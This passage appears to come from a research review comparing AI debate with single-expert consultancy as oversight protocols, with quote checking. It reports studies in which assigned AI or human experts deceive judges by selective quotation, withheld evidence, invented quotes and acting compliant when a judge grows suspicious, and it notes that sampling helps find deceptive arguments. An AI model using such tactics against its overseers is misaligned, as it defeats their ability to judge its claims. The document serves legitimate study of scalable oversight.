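The model can also include the two kinds of checking error. Let b be the probability that the checker rejects a genuine decisive quote, and a the probability that it accepts the invented one from the expert with the wrong answer. The correct side then has a verified decisive quote with probability h = r(1 − b), and the wrong side has one with probability a. If only one debater has such a quote, the judge sides with that debater. If both or neither have one, the judge flips a coin. This gives:

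D = 1/2 + (h − a)/2

C = 1/2 + s(h − a)/2

Debate advantage = (1 − s)(h − a)/2

With r = 0.6, s = 0.2, b = 0.1 and a = 0.2, h is 0.54. Debate accuracy falls from 80% to 67%, while consultancy accuracy falls only from 56% to 53.4% because consultancy gained less from the checking. The debate advantage therefore shrinks from 24 to 13.6 points.

False acceptances do more damage than false rejections at the same rate, because a false rejection matters only if the correct expert found the decisive quote, while in this model the wrong expert always has an invented quote to submit. The advantage would be 21.6 points with b = 0.1 and no false acceptances, but 20 points with a = 0.1 and no false rejections. If a exceeded h, the marks would mislead judges more often than they helped, and debate would do worse than consultancy.

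These figures assume that only the expert with the wrong answer invents quotes. In *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification*, a partisan expert produces good evidence when it supports the expert's side and manufactures bad evidence otherwise. The experts always contradict each other, but one of them always gives the judge the good evidence available. Debaters in the QuALITY experiments might behave similarly, except that the one with the correct answer can fail to find the decisive quote. If debaters and consultants with the correct answer also invent a quote when they fail to find it, the debate advantage with the errors above rises from 13.6 to 16.8 points, because some false acceptances then favour the correct answer.

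The model also holds the experts' behaviour fixed. A checker with a low false acceptance rate might discourage experts from inventing quotes altogether, and they might learn to exploit a checker whose errors are predictable. A constant a cannot represent either response.

### An expert that chooses its side

In all the calculations above, the consultant is assigned an answer to defend. The post *Open consultancy* argues that researchers should compare debate with an expert who chooses which answer to defend. It proposes training the expert with a reward based on how likely the judge thinks the chosen answer is to be correct, then taking that answer as the final one. If the truth is easier to argue for, even an expert with bad intentions learns to choose it.

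One of the post's toy models resembles the QuALITY experiments. The experts quote from a large body of text, but the judge understands only Spanish, and few of the quotes are in Spanish. A Spanish quote supporting the correct answer makes the judge certain of it. Any other quote leaves the judge at 50%. The experts don't know that the judge understands only Spanish. They see only that the judge sometimes recognises the truth, apparently at random.

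In a debate, the judge gets the answer right when the relevant text is in Spanish and otherwise guesses. If the text is in Spanish for 10% of questions, debate accuracy is 55%, because it depends on whether the judge understands the evidence on each question. An open consultant learns from the judge's average response across questions. It is right every time, because defending the correct answer is the only way to benefit from the questions where the judge can understand the evidence.

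Another toy model in the post replaces language with noise. Arguments for the correct answer are slightly more convincing on average, but how convincing each argument is also varies widely at random, and the expert cannot predict this variation. Debate is then right only about half the time, since the noise usually decides which argument looks better. The open consultant always does best by choosing the correct side, because its arguments are more convincing on average.

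This second model assumes that seeing the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing the judge finds either one, which the post itself calls somewhat unrealistic. The assumption rules out rebuttal, so neither expert can use a quote to refute the other's case. A researcher replying to the post objected to this assumption in particular. He argued that a lone expert could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one. In a debate, comparing the two arguments would help the judge choose. Without that comparison, he saw no guarantee that true arguments would be more convincing than false ones.

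Another reply, from a researcher who had worked on debate and consultancy experiments, pointed out that debaters could choose their sides too. A model trained to win debates would pick the answer it expected to win with. In the Spanish example, that would be the correct answer every time, so the open consultant's 100% comes from letting the expert choose and trusting the choice, rather than from using one expert instead of two. The post's author agreed that debate gets the same benefit when it provides the training signal. In the original post, the author had given a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the expert with reinforcement learning.

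The Spanish model also shows how checking could help a single expert more than two. Suppose there is no quote checker and either side can invent a Spanish quote. The debate judge then guesses every time, and accuracy falls from 55% to 50%. The open consultant no longer has a reason to prefer the truth, because a false answer is now just as convincing. A consultant who chose at random would be right 50% of the time, and one who wanted to mislead could be wrong every time. Checking would therefore add 5 points to debate but at least 50 points to open consultancy.

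## Experiments that compare debate with consultancy while quotes are checked

Theory leaves the sign of the verification asymmetry open, but the arguments on both sides allow debate to beat consultancy while a checker marks the quotes. Several research teams have compared the two protocols under that condition, using people or language models as experts. These are their main results from 2023 and 2024, in percent and percentage points:

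| Study | Experts | Judges | D_on | C_on | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88 | 78 | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 77 | 68 | 9 |

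GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are now old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

The checker ran in both protocols, so each row provides only D_on and C_on, and comparing rows doesn't supply D_off or C_off. Debate's advantage ranges from −2 to 22 points even though the experts in every row could offer checked quotes, so this variation must come from other factors, such as the experts' skill, the judges' habits, the protocol's rules or chance.

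Khan and colleagues also measured how accurate judges were without any help from experts. This "naive" baseline was 60% for people, on a separate set of 24 questions, and 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. Debate raised accuracy above the baseline by 28 points for both kinds of judge, and consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and 6 for the model. These gains don't show what the quote checker adds, because a naive judge sees no arguments at all.

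### People as experts

Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest debates on QuALITY questions in 2022. The debaters were people, and neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the accuracy of human judges, who could look at the whole passage for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that these judges learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters' arguments and excerpts. They also point out that the debaters faced at most one refutation, so they had less reason to avoid claims that would not survive further questioning. Because the judges could check some of the evidence themselves, the results do not provide a D_on for hidden passages.

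Michael and colleagues hid the passage completely. Their 19 participants took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a Master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). These figures give a rough 95% interval for the difference of about 0 to 21 percentage points, so the data favour debate but leave the size of its advantage uncertain.

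The timing of the experiment may have favored debate. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the result remained just significant (p = 0.049), but this does not remove the effect of practice. By the time the team began regular feedback sessions, participants already had a lot of experience with human debates but were still getting used to consultancy.

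Judges saw more verified text in consultancies than in debates, so a shortage of checked quotes does not explain why consultancy did worse. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average and revealed 5.8% of the story, while debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5%. Dishonest consultants still deceived judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotes because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

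The judges' scores show that the extra rounds helped little. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue, so answering "50%" at the start would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. The average consultancy judge would therefore have scored better by answering "50%" at the start.

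### The GPT-4 null result

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the debate advantage disappeared. The human judges chose correctly in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 could quote from the story under the same limits as the human experts, and its prompt included examples from their debates and consultancies.

GPT-4 made poor use of the quotes. Two GPT-4 debaters together provided 127 characters of new quotes per round, about a third of what human debaters provided. Of the text GPT-4 quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges also gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well it responded to its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. A second GPT-4 expert therefore added little new evidence or rebuttal.

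GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gives the judge a strong signal, while an honest consultant never provides a comparable reason to be sure. Compared with human experts, GPT-4 lowered debate accuracy by six points and raised consultancy accuracy by six points, which removed debate's advantage.

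This shows that a quote checker is not enough to make debate better than consultancy. In the small theoretical model, debate's advantage shrinks if honest experts rarely show the decisive quote. A checker verifies the quotes that experts submit, but it does not help them find better ones. If the honest debater misses the decisive line, the judge still has to guess, even if many other quotes are verified. The model also assumes that a dishonest consultant lies convincingly. If the consultant lies unconvincingly, the judge has less need of an opponent to expose it.

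But this is a small experiment. A rough 95% interval for GPT-4's debate advantage runs from −15 to +11 points, which includes the 10-point advantage the same team found with human experts. Better prompts might also have improved GPT-4's performance. In their first pilot with human judges, Khan and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token context window and no best-of-N sampling, and debate beat consultancy. However, that pilot had no word limits, so the two debaters may have given the judge more text than the consultant did.

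### Stronger experts and a larger trial

For their main trial, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling as the expert in both protocols. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well each agreed with the others and explained their decisions. They selected the judges without using the answer key, because real overseers would not have one. Over four weeks, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, without being told whether they were right. Their accuracy was 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy. The difference was clear in the static trials (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048).

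The 953 judgements provide less information than 953 judgements on separate questions would, because about 20 concern each question and questions vary in difficulty. But the result does not depend on this one set of questions. The team ran seven smaller experiments beforehand, with other questions and with varying models, prompts and length limits. Across these and the main trial, accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that included both.

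After the fourth pilot, 16 judges filled in a feedback form, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotes to decide. This doesn't show how much the verification marks mattered, because a judge who trusts any text that looks like a quotation would give the same answer.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy, a gap more than twice as large as with human judges. The gap was larger mostly because GPT-4-Turbo did worse in consultancy, where it scored 24 points lower than the human judges, compared with 12 points lower in debate. When it could read the story itself, it scored 92.5%. On a set of 400 questions, each of the model judges was also more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

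A likely reason is that the model agrees too easily. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* points out, GPT-4-Turbo accepted the answers of the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Such a judge cannot be very accurate, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the share of correct consultants that the judge accepts, and q the share of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each:

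Consultant win rate: W = (p + q)/2

Consultancy accuracy: C = (1 + p − q)/2

If the consultants' win rate W is above one half, accuracy C is highest when the judge accepts every correct consultant. The acceptance rates are then p = 1 for correct consultants and q = 2W − 1 for incorrect ones, so C = 3/2 − W. At a win rate of 90%, accuracy can't exceed 60%, regardless of the quotes. Debate has no such limit, because the judge can agree with only one of the two debaters.

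The 22-point advantage therefore reflects both what a second expert contributes and how badly this particular judge handles a single expert. A quote checker would not fix the judge's difficulty with a single expert. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them. Checking quotes makes less difference with such a judge than with one that follows the verification marks.

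### More persuasive experts

For debate to remain useful as AI systems improve, judges should not become easier to fool as the experts get better at arguing. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters based on four language models. They varied how persuasive the debaters were by sampling different numbers of arguments or by having another model criticise drafts for revision. They then calculated each debater's Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, from its debates against the others on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on another 400 questions.

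Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. In matches between different debaters, debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, which may explain the rise in accuracy. The upward trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, though they were less accurate overall. The trend was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose among the sampled arguments and GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge.

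Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters. In an experiment with 32 questions and 519 judgements, the experts were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 rated lower than GPT-4-Turbo. Debate accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. All of these experiments had the quote system, so the system alone does not guarantee accuracy as high as in the main trial.

In consultancy, more persuasive experts made the GPT-4-Turbo judge less accurate. Sampling more arguments improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selecting from more samples helps wrong answers more, by finding deceptive arguments. The accuracy ceiling calculated above also contributes, because once consultants win more than half the time, each additional point of win rate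 lowers that ceiling by a point.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with consultancy using a less agreeable judge. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the human judgements from the two earlier studies because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. For the experts, they used a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which they trained first to imitate existing debates and then to debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured whichever left the judge more confident in the model's side by the end of the debate, regardless of whether that side was correct. They trained a consultant in a similar way, without an opponent.

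On 433 test questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version trained only to imitate (p < 10⁻⁶). With consultants, accuracy did not change noticeably, although their win rate increased from 36% to 50%. At those win rates, the ceiling on accuracy is at least 86%, far above the judge's average of 68%. In both studies, debate improved with more persuasive experts. Their results differ on whether consultancy gets worse, and the judge's readiness to agree may explain much of the difference.

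Training also changed how much the experts quoted. After self-play training, the debater used 96% more quoted words than before. The consultant used 70% fewer after training, though this change was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotes repeated ones from the first. An opponent with better evidence may make a debater's unsupported claims look weak, whereas a consultant can make such claims unchallenged. If so, the checker would have more to verify in debate than in consultancy after both kinds of expert are trained.

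### Both sides without rebuttal

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses double consultancy to separate the effect of seeing both cases from the effect of rebuttal. The researchers also tested "ensembled" consultancy, in which the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers average the two results. Averaging cancels out a judge's general tendency to believe or doubt consultants.

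These are the average accuracies over all stages of training:

| Protocol | What it adds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate judgement of the other case | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Each expert sees and can answer the other's case | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine points over single consultancy thus appear without any rebuttal, and rebuttal may not account for all of the other two. The debater learned to argue against an opponent, while all three kinds of consultancy used speeches from the same consultant, which was trained to persuade on its own. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect better opening arguments from the debater. In another test, the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither debater could respond to the other, as after two-turn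 debates.

A simple explanation is that the honest expert usually shows the decisive quote whether or not they have seen the opposing case. The debate about Teena's hike was an exception, because the dinner scene came up only in reply to the opponent.

The experts' limited ability may also have reduced the value of rebuttal. In one published transcript, a fully trained debater starts to answer its opponent, then repeats one fragment of a quote dozens of times. More capable debaters might gain more from reading each other's arguments. However, Khan and colleagues found that with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

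The result suggests that researchers studying the verification asymmetry should examine how checking affects a judge who sees two independent sets of quotes. If verified marks mainly help the judge compare the evidence for each answer, they should help double consultancy nearly as much as debate. If they mainly help the judge settle disputes between the experts about what the story says, debate should benefit more. To test this, researchers would need to run double consultancy with and without the checker.

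### Other articles and weaker judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extends the comparison to judges weaker than the experts and to articles other than QuALITY's stories. Its three hidden-article ("extractive") tasks, QuALITY, BoolQ and the modified GPQA, had 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

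On these tasks, the judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy or with no help. But Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than when it answered without the article. Checked quotes and two opposed experts do not help much if the judge cannot follow the argument. All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so even a weak judge lost information by relying on the debaters.

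The three datasets differ in how well they test the value of hidden evidence. BoolQ draws on Wikipedia articles, so Gemini may already know many of the facts behind its questions. In the GPQA version, an expert defending the wrong answer has to argue against the text it quotes from. QuALITY's stories contain more genuine material that a dishonest expert can use. An average over all three therefore mixes questions where selective quotation is easy with others where it is hard.

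More persuasive debaters again led to higher judge accuracy on the extractive tasks, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. This test used only opening arguments from five debaters. Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini's rating as a debater without significantly raising judge accuracy, so more persuasive debaters do not always make judges more accurate.

The ranking also depends on who chooses the answer. In cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, open consultancy gave higher accuracy on extractive tasks than the corresponding version of debate. Gemini had chosen correctly on 88% of these questions, so trusting it usually led to the right answer. In debate, the opponent sometimes talked the judge out of a correct answer, but it also helped the judge reject more incorrect ones. Debate's lead in the main comparison therefore applies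 to experts who are wrong half the time.

### Word limits, judge questions and concessions

Debate could have an advantage simply because it gives the judge more to read. Khan and colleagues noticed this possibility during their pilots, and in the sixth they gave both protocols the same total word count. Debate still outperformed consultancy in that pilot, which had 16 questions and 318 judgements. Controlling for length is especially important with model judges, because GPT-4-Turbo rated debaters more highly when they wrote longer arguments.

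Debate and consultancy have the same total word limit, but over three rounds a debater has 450 words to defend an answer, while a consultant has 900. An honest consultant therefore has more room than an honest debater to present the decisive quote. If the extra room matters, debate won even though the word limits favoured consultancy.

By contrast, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives consultants and debaters the same limit of 150 words per turn, so a judge can read twice as much text, and twice as many quotes, in a debate. This probably does not explain all of debate's advantage, since cutting both protocols from three turns to one had no significant effect on accuracy. But it makes the size of that advantage harder to compare with the results of the other studies.

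The protocols also differed in that judges in the static human trials could question consultants but not debaters. Human judges were equally accurate in static debate and in interactive debate, where they could ask questions. For model judges, interaction lowered debate accuracy.

Questions may be more useful in consultancy, where only the judge can challenge the expert. When Khan and colleagues extended the protocols to as many as six rounds, accuracy with model judges increased in consultancy but not in debate. They suggest that repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Debate's 22-point advantage with the GPT-4-Turbo judge was measured over three rounds, and longer consultancies would probably have reduced it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge asks the consultant no questions, so the 68%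 accuracy in consultancy measures how well a judge can evaluate an unchallenged speech.

Experts who concede can also distort the results. Khan and colleagues saw both debaters and consultants concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Choosing the most tempting wrong answers reduced the problem, and the team also revised its prompts to make concessions rarer. The rate was sensitive to wording, and one small change to the consultant prompt led to concessions on an additional 3% of questions.

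Concessions raise accuracy in both protocols, but the gains can differ. Suppose that experts arguing for the wrong answer concede 10% of the time and that the judge always notices. If the judge would otherwise be right in 85% of debates, concessions add 1.5 points to debate accuracy. If the judge would otherwise reject 60% of incorrect consultants, concessions add 2 points to consultancy accuracy. The gain is larger because, although only half of the consultants are incorrect, the judge makes more mistakes with them. For an agreeable judge who would reject only 20% of incorrect consultants, the gain is 4 points. In these examples, equal concession rates would slightly reduce debate's advantage over consultancy. Concessions would create a false advantage for debate only if debaters conceded considerably more often than consultants.

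## Transcripts: how judges go wrong when every quote is genuine

Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong answer from the human judges in their main trial, 161 of 953 judgements, to find out why judges still make mistakes when a checker is running. For each one, they read the transcript, the judge's written explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled the errors that had contributed. The judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies (a little over 100) and 12% of debates (a little under 60).

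One judgement could get several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table lists the main labels and converts their percentages into rates per 100 transcripts, including those that judges got right.

| Label | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates | Per 100 consultancies | Per 100 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from the incorrect consultant | 74% | – | 16 | – |
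| Correct expert chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% | 3 | 8 |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| Judge trusted an incorrect consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – | 3 | – |
| Correct debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | – | 26% | – | 3 |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% | 1 | 3 |
| Correct expert used unverified quotes | 3% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

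### When the decisive quote never reaches the judge

In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge could not get at the evidence against it. As the theory of selective quotation predicts, these consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it, and the judges' questions often failed to bring those out. Judges got 22 of every 100 consultancies wrong, so withheld evidence contributed to a wrong judgement in about 16 of every 100, compared with 12 wrong judgements from all causes in every 100 debates. Only half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so withheld evidence contributed to a wrong judgement in about one in three of their consultancies.

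The debates are a reason to doubt that an opponent would have corrected these 16 judgements. In two thirds of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer chose poor quotes. Often the story contained a line that clearly proved that answer or refuted the opponent, and the debater did not use it. Some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds instead of presenting new ones. So in about 8 of every 100 debates, the judge went wrong at least partly because an honest expert with access to the whole story picked the wrong lines.

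This failure is much the same as the consultancy problem, since in both the judge never sees the quote that would have helped most, although the table lists this one as a debater's error and the other as a judge's. Honest consultants also chose poor quotes in 3 of every 100 consultancies. Adding those gives 19 consultancies per 100 in which missing evidence contributed to a wrong judgement, compared with 8 debates per 100. This 11-point difference is about as large as debate's whole advantage in accuracy. On these labels, a second expert more than halves the problem of missing evidence.

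There are other reasons for caution. The researchers did the coding themselves, knowing that every judgement they coded was wrong. They did not code the consultancies that judges got right, so it is hard to know how much withholding evidence raises the chance of an error. Many of the dishonest consultants whom judges rejected had presumably withheld evidence too. The consultancies that judges got wrong had about 1.4 labels on average, so showing the judge the missing quote would not always have prevented the error. Even if the judgements were independent, the gap between 16 and 12 has a standard error of more than 2 points.

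The label "could not extract key evidence" may also be unfair to the human judges, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the static consultancies. A better questioner might have found more, although Khan's team saw no significant difference between the two versions.

Some judges caught incorrect consultants far more often than others did, while accuracy in debate varied less between judges. This fits the idea that a few judges are sceptical about missing evidence and most are not. But each judge saw only about eleven incorrect consultants, so chance would produce a wide spread even among equally sceptical judges.

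### Errors with human experts

Michael and colleagues had already analyzed the transcripts by human experts in a similar way. In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. These percentages correspond to totals of 25 wrongly judged consultancies and 24 wrongly judged debates.

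The most common causes are therefore the same in both studies, but only one study supports the claim that errors involving withheld evidence are more frequent in consultancy than errors of any kind are in debate. In the study with human experts, withheld evidence contributed to errors in about 14 of every 100 consultancies, while judges got 16 of every 100 debates wrong. With so few errors, the difference could easily be chance.

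Human judges also made more mistakes of their own in these debates. In 38% of the misjudged debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played on a false intuition. A quarter of the misjudged debates ended after a single round, before either debater could refute the other's opening, compared with 8% of the misjudged consultancies. In another 8% of the misjudged debates, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could answer the judge's new reasoning. Michael's team suggests requiring an extra round in such cases, which could raise debate accuracy without changing the quote checker.

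The team expects better experts to reduce errors in debate, because honest debaters would miss less evidence, and to increase errors in consultancy, because dishonest consultants would hide evidence better. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, so the prediction needs testing.

Their judges found consultancies considerably harder to judge than debates because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. But they did not allow enough for this in their probabilities. At confidence levels below 90%, they tended to be overconfident in consultancies and underconfident in debates.

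### The planted invoice

One published consultancy shows how little a dishonest expert needs to leave out. The story, *The Cool War*, is a spy comedy about Pashkov, a Soviet agent ordered to kidnap an American colonel in Stockholm and take his place. On the way, he sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

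The human consultant had to defend the distractor and had a very good quote for it. When the Cubans ask Pashkov what he is delivering, he replies, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant kept returning to this line, linking it to the Cold War and the Cuban missile crisis.

The judge was suspicious from early on and tried several sensible tactics. After the consultant typed out some passages without certification, the judge insisted on seeing only highlighted quotes. The judge also asked what a dishonest expert would quote for the other answer. The consultant seemed to cooperate, mentioning that the Cubans are later caught with a cache of weapons but calling this a "tough sell" as evidence. Participants had discussed this strategy in their feedback sessions, where one piece of advice for dishonest consultants was to act compliant if the judge became suspicious.

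Next the judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, and got both, but neither helped. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 60%, while noting that evidence might still be hidden.

Before entering the colonel's hospital room, Pashkov "dropped the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" on the front seat of a stolen car. The transcripts give the position of each certified quote in the story, and one of the consultant's quotes starts only about thirty words after this sentence. The consultant's quote about the arrest ends a few lines before Pashkov hears that the Cubans "say they've been framed by a fat little Russian", which is a fair description of him. The consultant may have left these lines out deliberately or lost track of a confusing plot, but the judge could not see them in either case.

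In a debate on the same question, the debater defending the correct answer quoted the line about the framing in their opening statement, but the judge still gave the distractor 70%. Under questioning, that debater quoted the sentence about the invoice. At the judge's request, the opponent quoted more of the arms sale, including Pashkov pocketing an invoice from the Cubans' table. Together, the two quotes showed Pashkov taking the invoice and planting it. The judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence, noting that the opponent had not contested the evidence.

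A third transcript shows that having an opponent is not always enough for the judge to decide. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, the honest debater described the planted invoice in its opening but quoted nothing about it. For three rounds, both debaters quoted only Pashkov's line about disturbances and disagreed about what it meant. In the fourth, both quoted a character who reports finding the invoice, and each claimed the quote supported its side. The judge stayed at 50% and complained about the lack of specifics.

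Michael's team chose these transcripts as interesting examples and called them "cherry-picked", so the transcripts illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

### How experts quote under a checker

Khan and colleagues also counted the quotes in debates between copies of the same model. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes. Weaker debaters more often used fake quotes or ones that matched the story poorly, and they repeated themselves more. Claude models used the most quotes, but their quotes were short. For every base model, best-of-N sampling or revision after criticism increased the number of verified quotes.

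The team thinks that reliable quoting is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's strength as a debater. But the experiment partly builds in this connection, because the prompts for the judge, the preference model and the critic all favoured verified quotes. The statistics therefore show that debaters do better with verified quotes when the judge rewards such quotes, but not whether they would do better with a judge who saw no marks. They also cover only debaters, so they don't show whether consultants quote as accurately.

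The human judges' answers to the feedback survey are consistent with this. 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and none said they usually decided after the first round. But the pilot just before the survey included only debates, and three more pilots followed before the main trial, so the answers describe how the judges worked before the trial whose errors the team analysed.

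Neither study's list of errors includes a category for judges believing an invented quote. In Khan's trial, unverified quotes from the honest side contributed to none of the debates that judges got wrong and only 3% of the consultancies they got wrong. So when the checker is running, the recorded errors come almost entirely from which genuine quotes the judge sees, and verification marks can't fix that.

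This mechanism would make the verification asymmetry positive, but both teams observed it only with the checker on. In the consultancy about Pashkov, the judge reached the wrong verdict despite the certified quotes, so removing certification could hardly have made it worse. In the debate, the correct verdict depended on the sentence about the invoice. Without certification, the opponent could have called that sentence a fake or invented a scene in which the Cubans lose the invoice themselves. If that had persuaded the judge, the checker would have helped only the debate; otherwise, it would have made no difference to either verdict.

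## Experiments that take the quotes away

In a short appendix, Khan and colleagues report an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, here the quotes, to find out what it contributes. Theirs appears to be the only test without quotes that covers both debate and consultancy.

### Quotes, arguments or both

The team tested three variants of both debate and consultancy. The experts could present only quotes from the story in the first, only arguments in their own words in the second, and both in the third, as in the main experiments. GPT-4-Turbo played the judge and the experts, with best-of-16 sampling for the experts.

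In both protocols, the judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotes together, and by far the most accurate with quotes alone. Khan and colleagues explain that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote. They conclude that any natural language helps these experts. Their main experiments still used arguments and quotes together, because people find that format easier to read and it is closer to how people use language models.

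The accuracies appear only in a bar chart, and the text gives their order but no figures. The order shows that quotes helped both debate and consultancy, but not which they helped more.

The result for quotes alone is surprising because debaters normally rebut with arguments, but the debate about Teena's hike suggests an explanation. Without commentary, the isotope debater's quotes show that Eddie explained physics, but not that he did so on the hike. The debater claimed this in commentary, and the claim was false. The opponent's quotes about searching all morning and then eating sandwiches need much less commentary. An opponent can also rebut with a quote alone, such as the mother's question at dinner.

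Bare quotes can still mislead. In the Tangier debate, "Scouting the place for thrill tourists" looks like a direct answer to what Paul is doing there, and a debater who can only quote cannot explain that someone else is speaking.

Khan and colleagues' other results are mixed on whether longer debates help the incorrect debater. Extra rounds of debate did not make the model judge more accurate, and the team infers that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive as rounds go on. But based on the scores that the preference model gave to candidate arguments, the incorrect debater's chances fell from round to round.

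### Two removals at once

The arguments-only variant removes both the quotes and the check on them. An honest expert can no longer show the judge the decisive line, which would lower accuracy even if dishonest experts lied no more than before. Khan and colleagues do not report how often experts invented events in this variant, so their explanation that lying became easier is plausible but untested.

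Separating the effect of quoting from the effect of checking requires another condition, in which experts can quote the story but nobody checks the quotes. The invented cases below, in percent and percentage points, show why that condition matters. In all of them, removing quotes altogether lowers accuracy by 16 points in debate and 4 points in consultancy.

| Invented case | Debate: checked / unchecked / no quotes | Consultancy: checked / unchecked / no quotes | Asymmetry from removing quotes | Asymmetry from removing only the check |
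|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the benefit comes from checking | 76 / 62 / 60 | 54 / 52 / 50 | +12 | +12 |
| Most of the benefit comes from quoting | 76 / 75 / 60 | 54 / 51 / 50 | +12 | −2 |
| Unchecked quotes do harm | 76 / 55 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 50 | +12 | +16 |

In the second case, debaters quote honestly enough, or catch each other's invented quotes often enough, that checking makes little difference to debate. The verification asymmetry is then slightly negative, although the ablation would make it seem large and positive. In the last case, invented quotes fool the judge so often that unchecked quoting is worse than no quoting, and the ablation understates the value of checking. The real ablation results are consistent with all of these cases.

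The published prompts don't show whether experts in the arguments-only variant could quote the story without a check. The prompts that Khan and colleagues print for debaters, consultants and their judges all describe the quote system, so they must come from the variants that had it. Experts could still have copied lines from the story in ordinary quotation marks if the team only deleted the instructions about tags, but they could only have paraphrased if the team also forbade quotation.

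The judge's instructions matter just as much, because a judge who still had the standard warning against untagged quotes would discount honest and dishonest quotations alike, while one without it might believe both.

Removing quotes also changes how the experts use their space. According to the standard prompts, a short paragraph and one quote take about 100 words, which is also the target length for a debater's whole argument. Without the quote, the debater has more room for narrative, which can be false.

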